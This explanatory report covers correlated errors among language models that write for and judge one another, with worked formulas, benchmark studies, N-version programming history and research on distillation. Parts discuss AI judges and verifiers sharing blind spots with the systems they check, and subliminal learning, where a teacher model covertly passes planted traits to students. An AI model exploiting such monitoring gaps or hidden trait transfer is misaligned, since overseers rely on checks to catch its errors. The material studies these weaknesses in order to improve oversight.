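# Correlated errors among AI systems that write for and judge one another

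## What it means for AI systems to fail together

Two systems have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict. The systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text or decisions in reply to a prompt. People use them to write résumés, articles, scientific papers and computer code, and also to score job applications, rank articles and review changes to programs. A language model acts as an AI judge when it scores or accepts the output of another model or a person. An AI judge's approval of another model's text is useful only if the judge can catch the mistakes that the writer tends to make, and two models with similar training data and methods may have the same weaknesses.

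Suppose a job applicant gives a language model notes about her working life and asks for a résumé. Her notes list two summer jobs in a hospital records office, five months in all. The draft opens with "two years of experience in medical records" but gives the correct dates further down, so anyone who adds them up will see the problem. The employer screens every application with a second language model, and recruiters look only at those with the top scores. If the screening model is bad at the same kind of sum as the drafting model, it will credit her with two years, and no one later in the process will have a reason to check.

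The example is invented, but both halves of it are common. Resume Genius, a résumé company, reports that AI screening of résumés rose from 35% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, based on its survey of hiring managers, though a vendor's figures are only a rough guide. On the applicants' side, the head of the hiring platform Greenhouse told Fortune (2025) that applying for jobs had never been easier, while employers could not tell which of their many applicants deserved attention.

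A pipeline is a chain in which one system's output becomes the next system's input. When the systems act for different parties with something to exchange, such as an applicant and an employer or a buyer and a seller, they form a machine-to-machine market.

The best counts of AI reviewing AI-written work come from software, because public code repositories record who proposed and who reviewed each change. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million changes that AI coding agents proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI tool reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and in more than four-fifths of those cases the same product had written the change. The count misses tools that leave no signature, and a human probably reviewed some of these changes as well. The share is higher in better-known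 projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes in repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Only 38.6% were reviewed, and 58.8% of those were reviewed by AI tools alone.

### Serial and parallel arrangements

The drafting model writes, and the screening model checks what it wrote. An error does damage if the drafting model makes it and the screening model misses it. The screening model's usefulness therefore depends only on how well it catches this particular drafting model's mistakes, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

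In a parallel arrangement, many systems decide on the same case. An employer might have a panel of several AI judges assess one résumé and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. If the judges share errors, adding more of them improves the verdict less than it would if their errors were independent. Or the applicant might send the résumé to thirty employers, each of which decides with its own screening model. A shared error then harms the applicant, but no employer can see the harm because each has a record only of its own rejection. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls such harms systemic because people can see them only by looking at one person's outcomes across many decision-makers.

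### The arithmetic of joint failure

Both arrangements rest on one quantity, the probability that two systems fail on the same item. Write p₁ and p₂ for their separate failure rates and ρ for the correlation between their failures. Then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The formula rearranges the textbook definition of correlation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for certification by groups of AI validators, defines ρ for two validators as the covariance of their failures divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Because each validator either fails or does not, the covariance is P(both fail) − p₁p₂ and each variance is p(1 − p). Solving for P(both fail) gives the formula above. The first term is the independence baseline, the probability that both would fail if their failures were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds.

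If a writer errs on 10% of items and a checker would miss an error on 20% of items, and these failures are independent, both fail on 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of items. If the failures are correlated, the joint rate changes by the correlation multiplied by √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.12. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 6 percentage points, and both fail on 8% of items.

Of 1,000 résumés, 100 contain an error. The independent checker passes 20 of those 100, while the correlated checker passes 80. The correlated checker's blind rate over all 1,000 résumés is still 20%, and the writer still errs on 10%, so testing each system on its own would show no difference between the two situations.

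A correlation of 0.5 also sounds milder than it is. Joint failures cannot exceed the writer's 10%, which caps ρ at two thirds for this pair. At 0.5 the pair has already suffered three quarters of the extra harm that correlation could do to it. (A correlation of 1 is possible only when the two failure rates are equal.)

Adding more checkers in sequence helps less than one might expect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes systems that return an answer only after several checks have all accepted it. In its example, half the answers are wrong at the start, each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one, and two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

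| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, at a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The row for two checks follows from the joint failure formula. With both rates at 0.3 and ρ at 0.3, a wrong answer slips past both checks 15.3% of the time, compared with 9% if the checks were independent. For the later rows, Han gives each wrong answer its own probability of fooling a check, so some are easy to catch and some are hard. Each check removes mostly easy ones, so the next check gets a harder set and adds less.

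Systems in a pipeline or market may have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that all of them tend to miss. This sets a minimum failure rate that more checks of the same kind can't reduce. If half of all answers start out wrong and one wrong answer in ten falls in the blind spot, then out of 100 answers, 50 are right and 5 are wrong in a way the checks can't catch. Even after the checks remove every other wrong answer, about 9% of the remaining answers (5 of 55) will be wrong. Han's remedy is to change the checker before adding more of the same, by using another model family (models from one provider or one base model that share data, weights or training methods) or another source of evidence.

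These results come from a model that Han tested only on synthetic data, and they don't establish the value of ρ in a real pipeline. The advice to test a checker on the errors its own writer makes still holds. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 openly available models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they were presented as coming from outside. Testing those models on planted mistakes from another source would have greatly overstated how well they caught their own.

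### Decisions, errors and taste

Researchers use "agreement", "homogeneity" and "correlation" for three different things.

Correlated decisions are the easiest to observe. For example, two screening models might reject the same applicants more often than they would by chance. These shared rejections may be entirely proper. Bommasani and colleagues mention people who apply for work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam, whom every firm should reject.

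A claim about correlated errors requires a ground truth, which is either the correct answer or a human label used in its place. Multiple-choice questions have a ground truth, but hiring mostly doesn't, so Bommasani and colleagues let "failure" mean either a wrong classification or a rejection, depending on the setting. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models rate résumés and used ratings they made themselves as the ground truth, conceding that these were subjective. Much of the evidence on hiring is therefore about decisions, and it supports claims about errors only as far as one trusts the human labels.

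Shared taste is a common preference among options that are all acceptable. If two screening models compare two résumés with identical facts, one written in short bullet points and the other in paragraphs, both models may prefer the bullet points. Neither has made a mistake. But if thirty employers' models share that preference, an applicant who writes in paragraphs is at a disadvantage with all thirty, and no test of factual accuracy will reveal it. Taste was also an early worry about recommendation algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) opens with a newspaper columnist's complaint that more and more people were enjoying the same songs, films and television shows.

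Agreement alone cannot distinguish these cases, and between two good systems it is almost no evidence of a shared flaw. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, because both will answer that many correctly. On yes-or-no questions they also agree on the 1% that both get wrong, for a total of 82%.

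High agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, either. If the errors of the same two models correlate at 0.5, the joint failure formula implies that both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, and their agreement rises to 91%. Someone who sees only the verdicts would find the pair more dependable, but the share of their agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 1.2% to 6%. For this reason, Kim and colleagues set aside the questions that models get right and measure how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

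### Monoculture, from crops to algorithms

The background condition is usually called monoculture, a term from farming, where a farmer who plants a single crop can lose all of it to one pathogen. Computer scientists used this comparison decades before language models. According to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013), engineers first proposed software diversity to protect against faults; Forrest and her colleagues then drew on biology to argue that it could limit the damage from any one security weakness, and Geer and co-authors described the dominance of Microsoft's Windows as a security threat. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, applied the comparison to credit scoring, where lenders' converging methods had failed together when the economy declined.

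Kleinberg and Raghavan define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model of two competing employers, monoculture can lower the average quality of hires even without a shock. Bommasani and colleagues widened the term to cover similar algorithms, such as those that share training data, and this report uses the wider sense. Monocultures form partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a count, now several years old, in which over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service.

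Monoculture describes what decision-makers have in common, and correlated errors are a possible result. For applicants, the worry is systemic exclusion, which means being rejected by every decision-maker they apply to. Kim and colleagues model this with employers who each rank all applicants and interview the top quarter. An applicant below the cutoff on every list is systemically excluded. If ten employers ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of applicants would get no interview. With twenty employers, the share would fall to 0.3%. If all the employers used the same ranking, it would stay at 75% regardless of how many there were.

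The farming comparison is weak here because blight destroys the harvest, whereas a bad screening model does not destroy the jobs. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that with a fixed number of jobs and applicants, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) Sharing an algorithm will probably change who is left without work, but they doubt that the change is for the worse. Their argument is about who finally gets hired, so it does not alter the interview figures or apply to the serial case, where a shared blind spot lets more errors through.

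## Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

The joint failure formula uses only whether each system failed, which is enough for a checker that either catches an error or misses it. But when models choose among several answers, two models can give different wrong answers to the same question. Their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, a warning that is missing when both give the same wrong answer. Some measures therefore also account for which wrong answer each model gave.

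In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, two models both score 80%. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those. Each model is wrong alone on another 8, and both are right on the remaining 72.

### Three measures on one example

The measure from Kim and colleagues uses only the joint errors:

agreement when both are wrong = 9 / 12 = 0.75

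Each question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. With n options, the chance level is 1/(n − 1). The measure keeps accuracy from inflating the result, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. If they had both been wrong on only 4 questions and had matched on 3, the result would still be 0.75.

Error consistency fills that gap. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, and Goel and colleagues took it as their starting point. It uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers. Write a₁ and a₂ for the two accuracies. Then

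c_obs = share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50

c_exp is the agreement that two independent models with these accuracies would reach by chance. The last line gives the pair's agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Error consistency equals the correlation ρ in the joint failure formula when the two models are equally accurate, and is somewhat closer to zero when they are not. For example, the writer and checker with failure rates of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.5 have an error consistency of 0.46.

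The weakness of this measure is that it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. All 12 joint failures would count in full even if the models had chosen different wrong options every time.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, to correct this. It keeps the last line of error consistency and changes what goes into it. If each model supplies only its chosen option, the calculation is

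c_obs = share of questions with the same answer, right or wrong = 0.72 + 0.09 = 0.81

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1) = 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653

CAPA = (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.45

Only the 9 matching errors now count as agreement, and the agreement expected by chance is lower because independent models would often pick different wrong options. With two options, only one is wrong, so CAPA reduces to error consistency.

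The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Observed agreement becomes Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o), summed over the options o and averaged over questions. The average probability on the correct option replaces accuracy. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that split their probability 49 to 51 and 51 to 49. These models have opposite top answers even though their probabilities hardly differ. Another pair, at 99 to 1 and 51 to 49, has the same top answer but very different confidence. The formula gives the two pairs nearly the same agreement, 0.50 and 0.51.

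A drawback of using probabilities is that the score falls when models are less confident. If a model puts 60% on the right answer and 40% on the wrong one in every two-option question, two identical copies of it have a CAPA of 0, the value for independent models. A rise in CAPA could therefore come from models growing more confident, so such a result is worth checking against the simple version.

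Changing the joint failures in the example shows how far the three measures can separate:

| Both models wrong | Same wrong answer | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA (simple version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 questions | 9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 12 questions | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 4 questions | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the models fail together far more often than chance predicts, but when they do, they pick wrong options as if at random. In the third row, they fail together no more often than independent models would. Error consistency matters most when choosing a pass-or-fail checker. For a panel that votes on answers, the count of identical errors matters more. That count is small in the third row, where 0.75 represents only 3 questions in 100.

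### Results for models from 2024 and earlier

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On the one from the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. On average, two models gave the same answer on 42% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 12.7% expected by chance, and every pair was above chance. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. The same average was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 97.5% of pairs were above chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

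Some of the pairs are closely related. Two Llama models from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. But the figure was 99.87% for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. In a regression, agreement was also higher between models that shared a provider or an architecture, and between more accurate models.

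An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of over 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. For each pair of models, it counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions they both missed, and expressed that count as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above chance. The lowest z-score for any pair was 2.97, and the median was 13.15.

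A z-score grows with the number of questions, so even a small effect can produce a high one. The median pair in Bradley shared about 4,600 errors. With that many questions and a chance level near 13%, a z-score of 13 means the agreement rate was only six or seven points above chance. Bradley's result is therefore better evidence that the overlap is real than that it is large. Kim and colleagues found agreement thirty points above chance on similar questions. They started from the 500 most accurate models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, many of which were variants of each other, and this may explain part of the difference.

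Goel and colleagues asked whether the overlap grows as models improve. They took 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, all from 2024 or earlier, and used their answers to MMLU-Pro and to Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They then averaged each model's CAPA with the other models in its group, excluding those by the same developer so that near-copies would not distort the result.

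More accurate models had higher average CAPA. The pattern held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most Big-Bench Hard tasks, which had at most 250 questions each and gave noisier estimates. It also held for the simple version of CAPA and for error consistency, so the models' growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. A measure of the distance between the models' probability distributions showed no clear trend.

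These studies support one another less than the same number of independent studies would. Goel and colleagues used the same leaderboard as Kim and colleagues and the same benchmark as Bradley, so any fault in the shared questions would affect more than one result.

### Wrong keys and tempting options

Models can appear to share mistakes because the test questions are faulty. Bradley found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular wrong option on each question would have drawn about 23% of them. Instead, its share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, but in six of those seven, the answer key was mistaken or the options included more than one correct answer.

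Bradley calls these cases exceptional and says that most keys are correct. Even a small share of wrong keys, however, matters more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, although the true answer is always among the options. Two models err independently, and when they err they pick one of the other options at random. They have no shared errors at all, so the three measures should give 0.33, 0 and 0. Marking their answers against the faulty key gives these values instead:

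| True accuracy of each model | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA (simple version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

If the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, two models that are each 95% accurate and err independently will both give the true answer on about 45 of those 50. Scoring against the key counts these identical correct answers as shared errors. On the other 950 questions, both models are wrong only two or three times, so nearly all of their apparent joint errors are errors in the key.

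Wrong answer keys could inflate Kim and colleagues' HELM figure much more than their Hugging Face figure. More than half of the HELM models scored 70% or better, and at that accuracy a 5% rate of wrong keys could account for about half of the gap between 0.33 and 0.60. On the Hugging Face questions, most models scored between about 35% and 60%, and there were usually ten options. For two independent models with 50% accuracy, the same rate of wrong keys would raise agreement only from 0.11 to 0.14, so the average of 0.42 must come mostly from something else.

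Wrong answer keys would also make similarity rise with accuracy, as Goel and colleagues found, but only weakly. If 5% of the keys were wrong on ten-option questions, the simple version of CAPA would rise from about 0.01 for models with 30% accuracy to 0.06 for models with 65%. Goel and colleagues measured 0.17 between two small models from different developers, which is more than wrong keys alone are likely to produce. Results from much stronger models on the same questions would be harder to trust, because measured similarity could rise even if the models' real errors had become more independent.

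Many wrong options are included because they look right, so two models with nothing else in common may choose the same one. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and more accurate models may prefer those. Bradley gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without the passage that contained the answer. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the question and left only the list of answers, the model still favored some answers over others, though its favorite sometimes changed.

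When two models choose the same wrong option because it is tempting, the shared error does as much damage in a pipeline as any other. Random guessing is therefore a fair baseline for estimating the harm from these errors. It doesn't correct for mistakes in the answer key, which can make two models appear to share an error when both answered correctly. Testing whether two particular models are unusually alike requires a stricter baseline, based on how often other models choose the same wrong option.

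Models may also favor a position in the list, such as option C, whatever it contains. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested this by rotating the options for 24 models. After overall skill, the largest pattern in the right and wrong answers followed the letter rather than the question. That result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller excess remained without it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for letter preferences by reshuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, so that the chance level includes matches caused by those preferences. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude matched more often than this baseline on a set of hard science questions, but they shared only 12 errors and the excess was not statistically significant.

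Goel and colleagues also tested whether stronger models look more alike merely because their remaining errors fall on harder questions. The researchers ranked the questions by the share of models that answered correctly and computed the average CAPA at each level of difficulty. The average stayed about the same, with a slight rise on the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

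This check cannot distinguish between the reasons a question is hard. A question with a wrong answer key will usually rank among the hardest, because good models miss it, and that is where the slight rise occurred. A real shared blind spot would produce the same pattern. The check also averages over all the accuracy groups, so it does not show whether the trend would hold on questions with verified keys. Finding out would require auditing the keys and rerunning the analysis.

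### Newer models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. They criticize CAPA for counting agreement on right answers, because a backup system matters when something fails. Their measure divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. In the worked example, that is 9/28, or 0.32.

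They then correct for chance in a way that allows for tempting options. The expected value is

[p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] · h

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and h is how often the other models, when two of them are wrong on a question, give the same wrong answer. As in CAPA, the final score is the excess over this value as a share of the largest possible excess. When Tieman and Markou sorted pairs by how differently the models write, the average score ran from 0.17 for the most similar pairs to 0.09 for the most different. Agreement above chance therefore persists in a 2026 set of models and under a stricter baseline.

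The baseline is still not strict enough, because the fraction in brackets assumes that the two models fail on independent sets of questions. A hard question or an incorrect answer key that causes every model to be marked wrong will therefore raise the score. In the worked example, the fraction is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. If h is one third, the corrected score is 0.30. If the other models always agreed on their wrong answers, h would be 1 and the score would fall only to 0.24. Most of the excess in this example comes from failing on the same questions, and allowing for tempting options reduces it only slightly. Tieman and Markou also hold accuracy constant in their main analysis, which is sensible for their purpose but does not test whether the trend reported by Goel and colleagues has continued.

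*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure. Among 15 models, those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is a raw rate, and the paper attributes much of it to attractive wrong options. Errors in the answer key are probably not the main cause, because for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the official answer, though a weak model can also match an incorrect key by luck.

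### Numbers and free text

Most tasks that people give language models don't come with a list of options. CAPA can be adapted to tasks with short answers, such as names or dates. Goel and colleagues count two answers as the same when they match exactly, and set the chance level at a₁a₂ because two independent models would almost never give the same wrong answer when the number of possible answers is unlimited. This method doesn't work for longer answers, where two models can make the same mistake in different words.

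When answers are numbers, researchers correlate the sizes of the models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in single answers from different small models correlated at 0.59. Averaging each model's answers to a question gave a correlation between models of 0.83, but a few questions with extreme values inflated it. More robust methods gave 0.64 to 0.67. The study also audited its answer key, a check that the multiple-choice results need too. It flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

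Shared errors are harder to interpret in forecasting because they can come from surprising events rather than shared blind spots. Two forecasters who say 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither has a blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with versions of Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that surprise doesn't fully explain the models' correlation. The comparison would be stronger if people had answered the same questions.

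Tieman and Markou approach open-ended text indirectly. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open prompts and used a file compressor to compare them. If two responses compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. The usual formula for this distance is

(C(xy) − min[C(x), C(y)]) / max[C(x), C(y)]

where C is the compressed length and xy is one response followed by the other. To remove similarity that comes merely from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the comparison on scrambled versions of the responses and subtracted what those predicted.

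Pairs that were farther apart on this corrected measure shared fewer errors on the benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning, the more obvious measure, hardly predicted shared errors once accuracy was held fixed. The compression measure needs no answer key or access to a model's internals. But it predicts shared errors only weakly, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel chosen with it gives better verdicts.

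## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Two models can fail on the same items without having anything in common, because some items are hard for all models. Engineers worked out the consequences for ordinary software in the 1980s, and their result holds even when programs share no parts.

### Hard items

In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write the same program separately, and the finished system takes a majority vote. The idea dates from 1978, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It was used mostly in safety-critical work because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Now that language models have made programs cheap to write, people have started to experiment with it again.

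The vote protects the system only if different versions fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separate work doesn't guarantee this. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The heart of their idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* puts it, is that θ differs from one input to the next. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

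P(both fail) = mean(θ²) = (mean θ)² + variance(θ)

The first term is the independence baseline. A variance is never negative, so any spread in difficulty pushes joint failure above that baseline.

Suppose that two programs are written by people who never spoke to each other. Half of the inputs never cause either program to fail, and each program has a 20% chance of failing on any input in the other half. Each program's average failure rate is 10%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs. Instead, both fail on half of 0.20², or 2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.11 in the joint failure formula.

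A wider spread in question difficulty produces more shared errors. In the earlier example of 100 test questions, two models with 80% accuracy were both wrong on 12 questions, compared with the 4 predicted by chance. Two unrelated models would also share 12 errors on average if each had a 60% chance of missing any question in the hardest third and never missed the others. But difficulty alone would not make them choose the same wrong option.

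In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Each version then went through a million tests, according to a summary by the engineer Jack Ganssle, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The researchers also asked the programmers which parts of the problem were hardest, and got very similar answers.

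Knight and Leveson said at the time that their conclusion applied to one program, but some advocates of N-version programming attacked it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which examined only whether versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool of programmers, which Eckhardt and Lee described as having a certain propensity to introduce faults that strike together. If the programs come from two pools, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty, the variance becomes a covariance:

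P(both fail) = (mean θ_A) · (mean θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)

If pool B is weak on exactly the half of the inputs that pool A always handles, joint failure in the example drops from 2% to zero. The issue for language models is therefore whether models from separate developers struggle with the same inputs or different ones. Leaderboard results are a poor guide to this, because a question that every model misses may be hard for anyone, or only for systems that learned from the same web pages.

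### Overlapping training text

Most leading models learn from large public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, as Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) note in *Monocultural Biases*. If thousands of those pages repeat a mistake and few correct it, several developers can independently train the mistake into their models. The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect.

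In a suggestive experiment reported in *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had one model invent a concept, for example in physics, and write a multiple-choice question about it. Other models then tried to answer. They chose the option that the first model had marked as correct far more often than chance would allow, even though the concept was made up and there were no facts about it to know.

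The models may have learned the same associations between words from the same text. They may also have similar habits when writing quiz questions, which make the intended answer stand out by its wording. Since the experiment compared finished models, it can't separate these explanations, or the effects of training text and post-training.

### Shared companies and components

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same components are more likely to produce the same outcomes. Kim and colleagues tested it on a large scale with a regression that estimates how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the overlap between their errors.

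| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumé ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

For the two leaderboards, the figures show how often two models agree when both are wrong. For résumés, they are correlations between the models' deviations from human ratings. The last row adds up three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two.

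On the Hugging Face questions, sharing both a company and an architecture raises two models' agreement from 0.398 to 0.540, but 0.398 is already far above the chance level of 0.127. The 0.398 isn't exactly the figure for an average unrelated pair, because Kim and colleagues included other characteristics in the regression, such as model size. Even so, most of the agreement above chance remains when two models share neither a company nor an architecture, so choosing models from different companies helps, but less than one might hope.

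These are correlations among existing models. Two models from one company may share training text, post-training data, engineers and a good deal of software, and the company coefficient combines the effects of all of these. The architecture coefficient also combines several effects, because the many variants on that leaderboard share starting weights as well as a design.

The effect of accuracy is even harder to interpret. On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as coming from the same company, although wrong answer keys could account for part of this. Good models may also come to represent the world in similar ways. Kim and colleagues cite research in which one model's internal representations could be translated into another's. Such similarity might explain some of the overlap in errors even when models share no components.

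### Training on another model's output

Developers often train one model, the student, on text or probabilities produced by another, the teacher. This is called distillation. A student that learns from a teacher's answers will learn some of its wrong answers too, and two students of the same teacher can inherit the same mistakes. (A judge may also score its own students too generously. This is called preference leakage and belongs with the biases of AI judges.)

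A teacher model can also pass on traits that appear nowhere in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student may then name cats much more often when asked for its favorite animal.

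Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different random weights. They also gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point should matter. On this evidence, subliminal learning seemed to be a hazard only among closely related models.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning can also occur between unrelated models. The researchers used sets of small models that differed in one ingredient at a time, such as the starting weights or the order of the training text. The public set meant to vary only the starting weights turned out to use the same ones throughout, so they retrained two models. They planted a preference for an animal in a teacher model, trained student models on numbers it generated, and compared them with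 control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

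The gains are percentage-point increases in the probability of the chosen animal. Chance would rarely put more than about 4% of runs in the middle column, so transfer between unrelated models is real, though much weaker than between related ones. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Tang and colleagues found that students from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage when the student instead wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In a wider set of tests, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was less hidden because the probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including animal names. Transfer fell sharply when the researchers removed those names in one version of the method.

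Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, but Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained the whole of a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the surrounding text. A student model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

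The evidence is causal, since the researchers planted the trait themselves and compared the students with matched controls. But they planted harmless preferences, mostly for animals, so we can only guess whether a shared blind spot in reading contracts or adding up dates would pass to students in the same way. The public sets of models that Tang and colleagues used could also help answer the question about training text. Someone could compare how often two models make the same errors when they share a training corpus and when they don't, with everything else held fixed.

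### Post-training and hiring decisions

Bone and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of ten openly available models. A base version has had only its initial training on general text. The models came from ten providers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral, and all were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

For each of 76 occupations, the researchers made ten comparisons, each with a vacancy and two applicants. They sampled the job titles, degrees and skills from data on real vacancies and careers. The model had to choose one applicant to interview. The researchers changed only the name and graduation year of one applicant, to suggest eight combinations of race, gender and age. They ran every variant twenty times, ten with each applicant listed first, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

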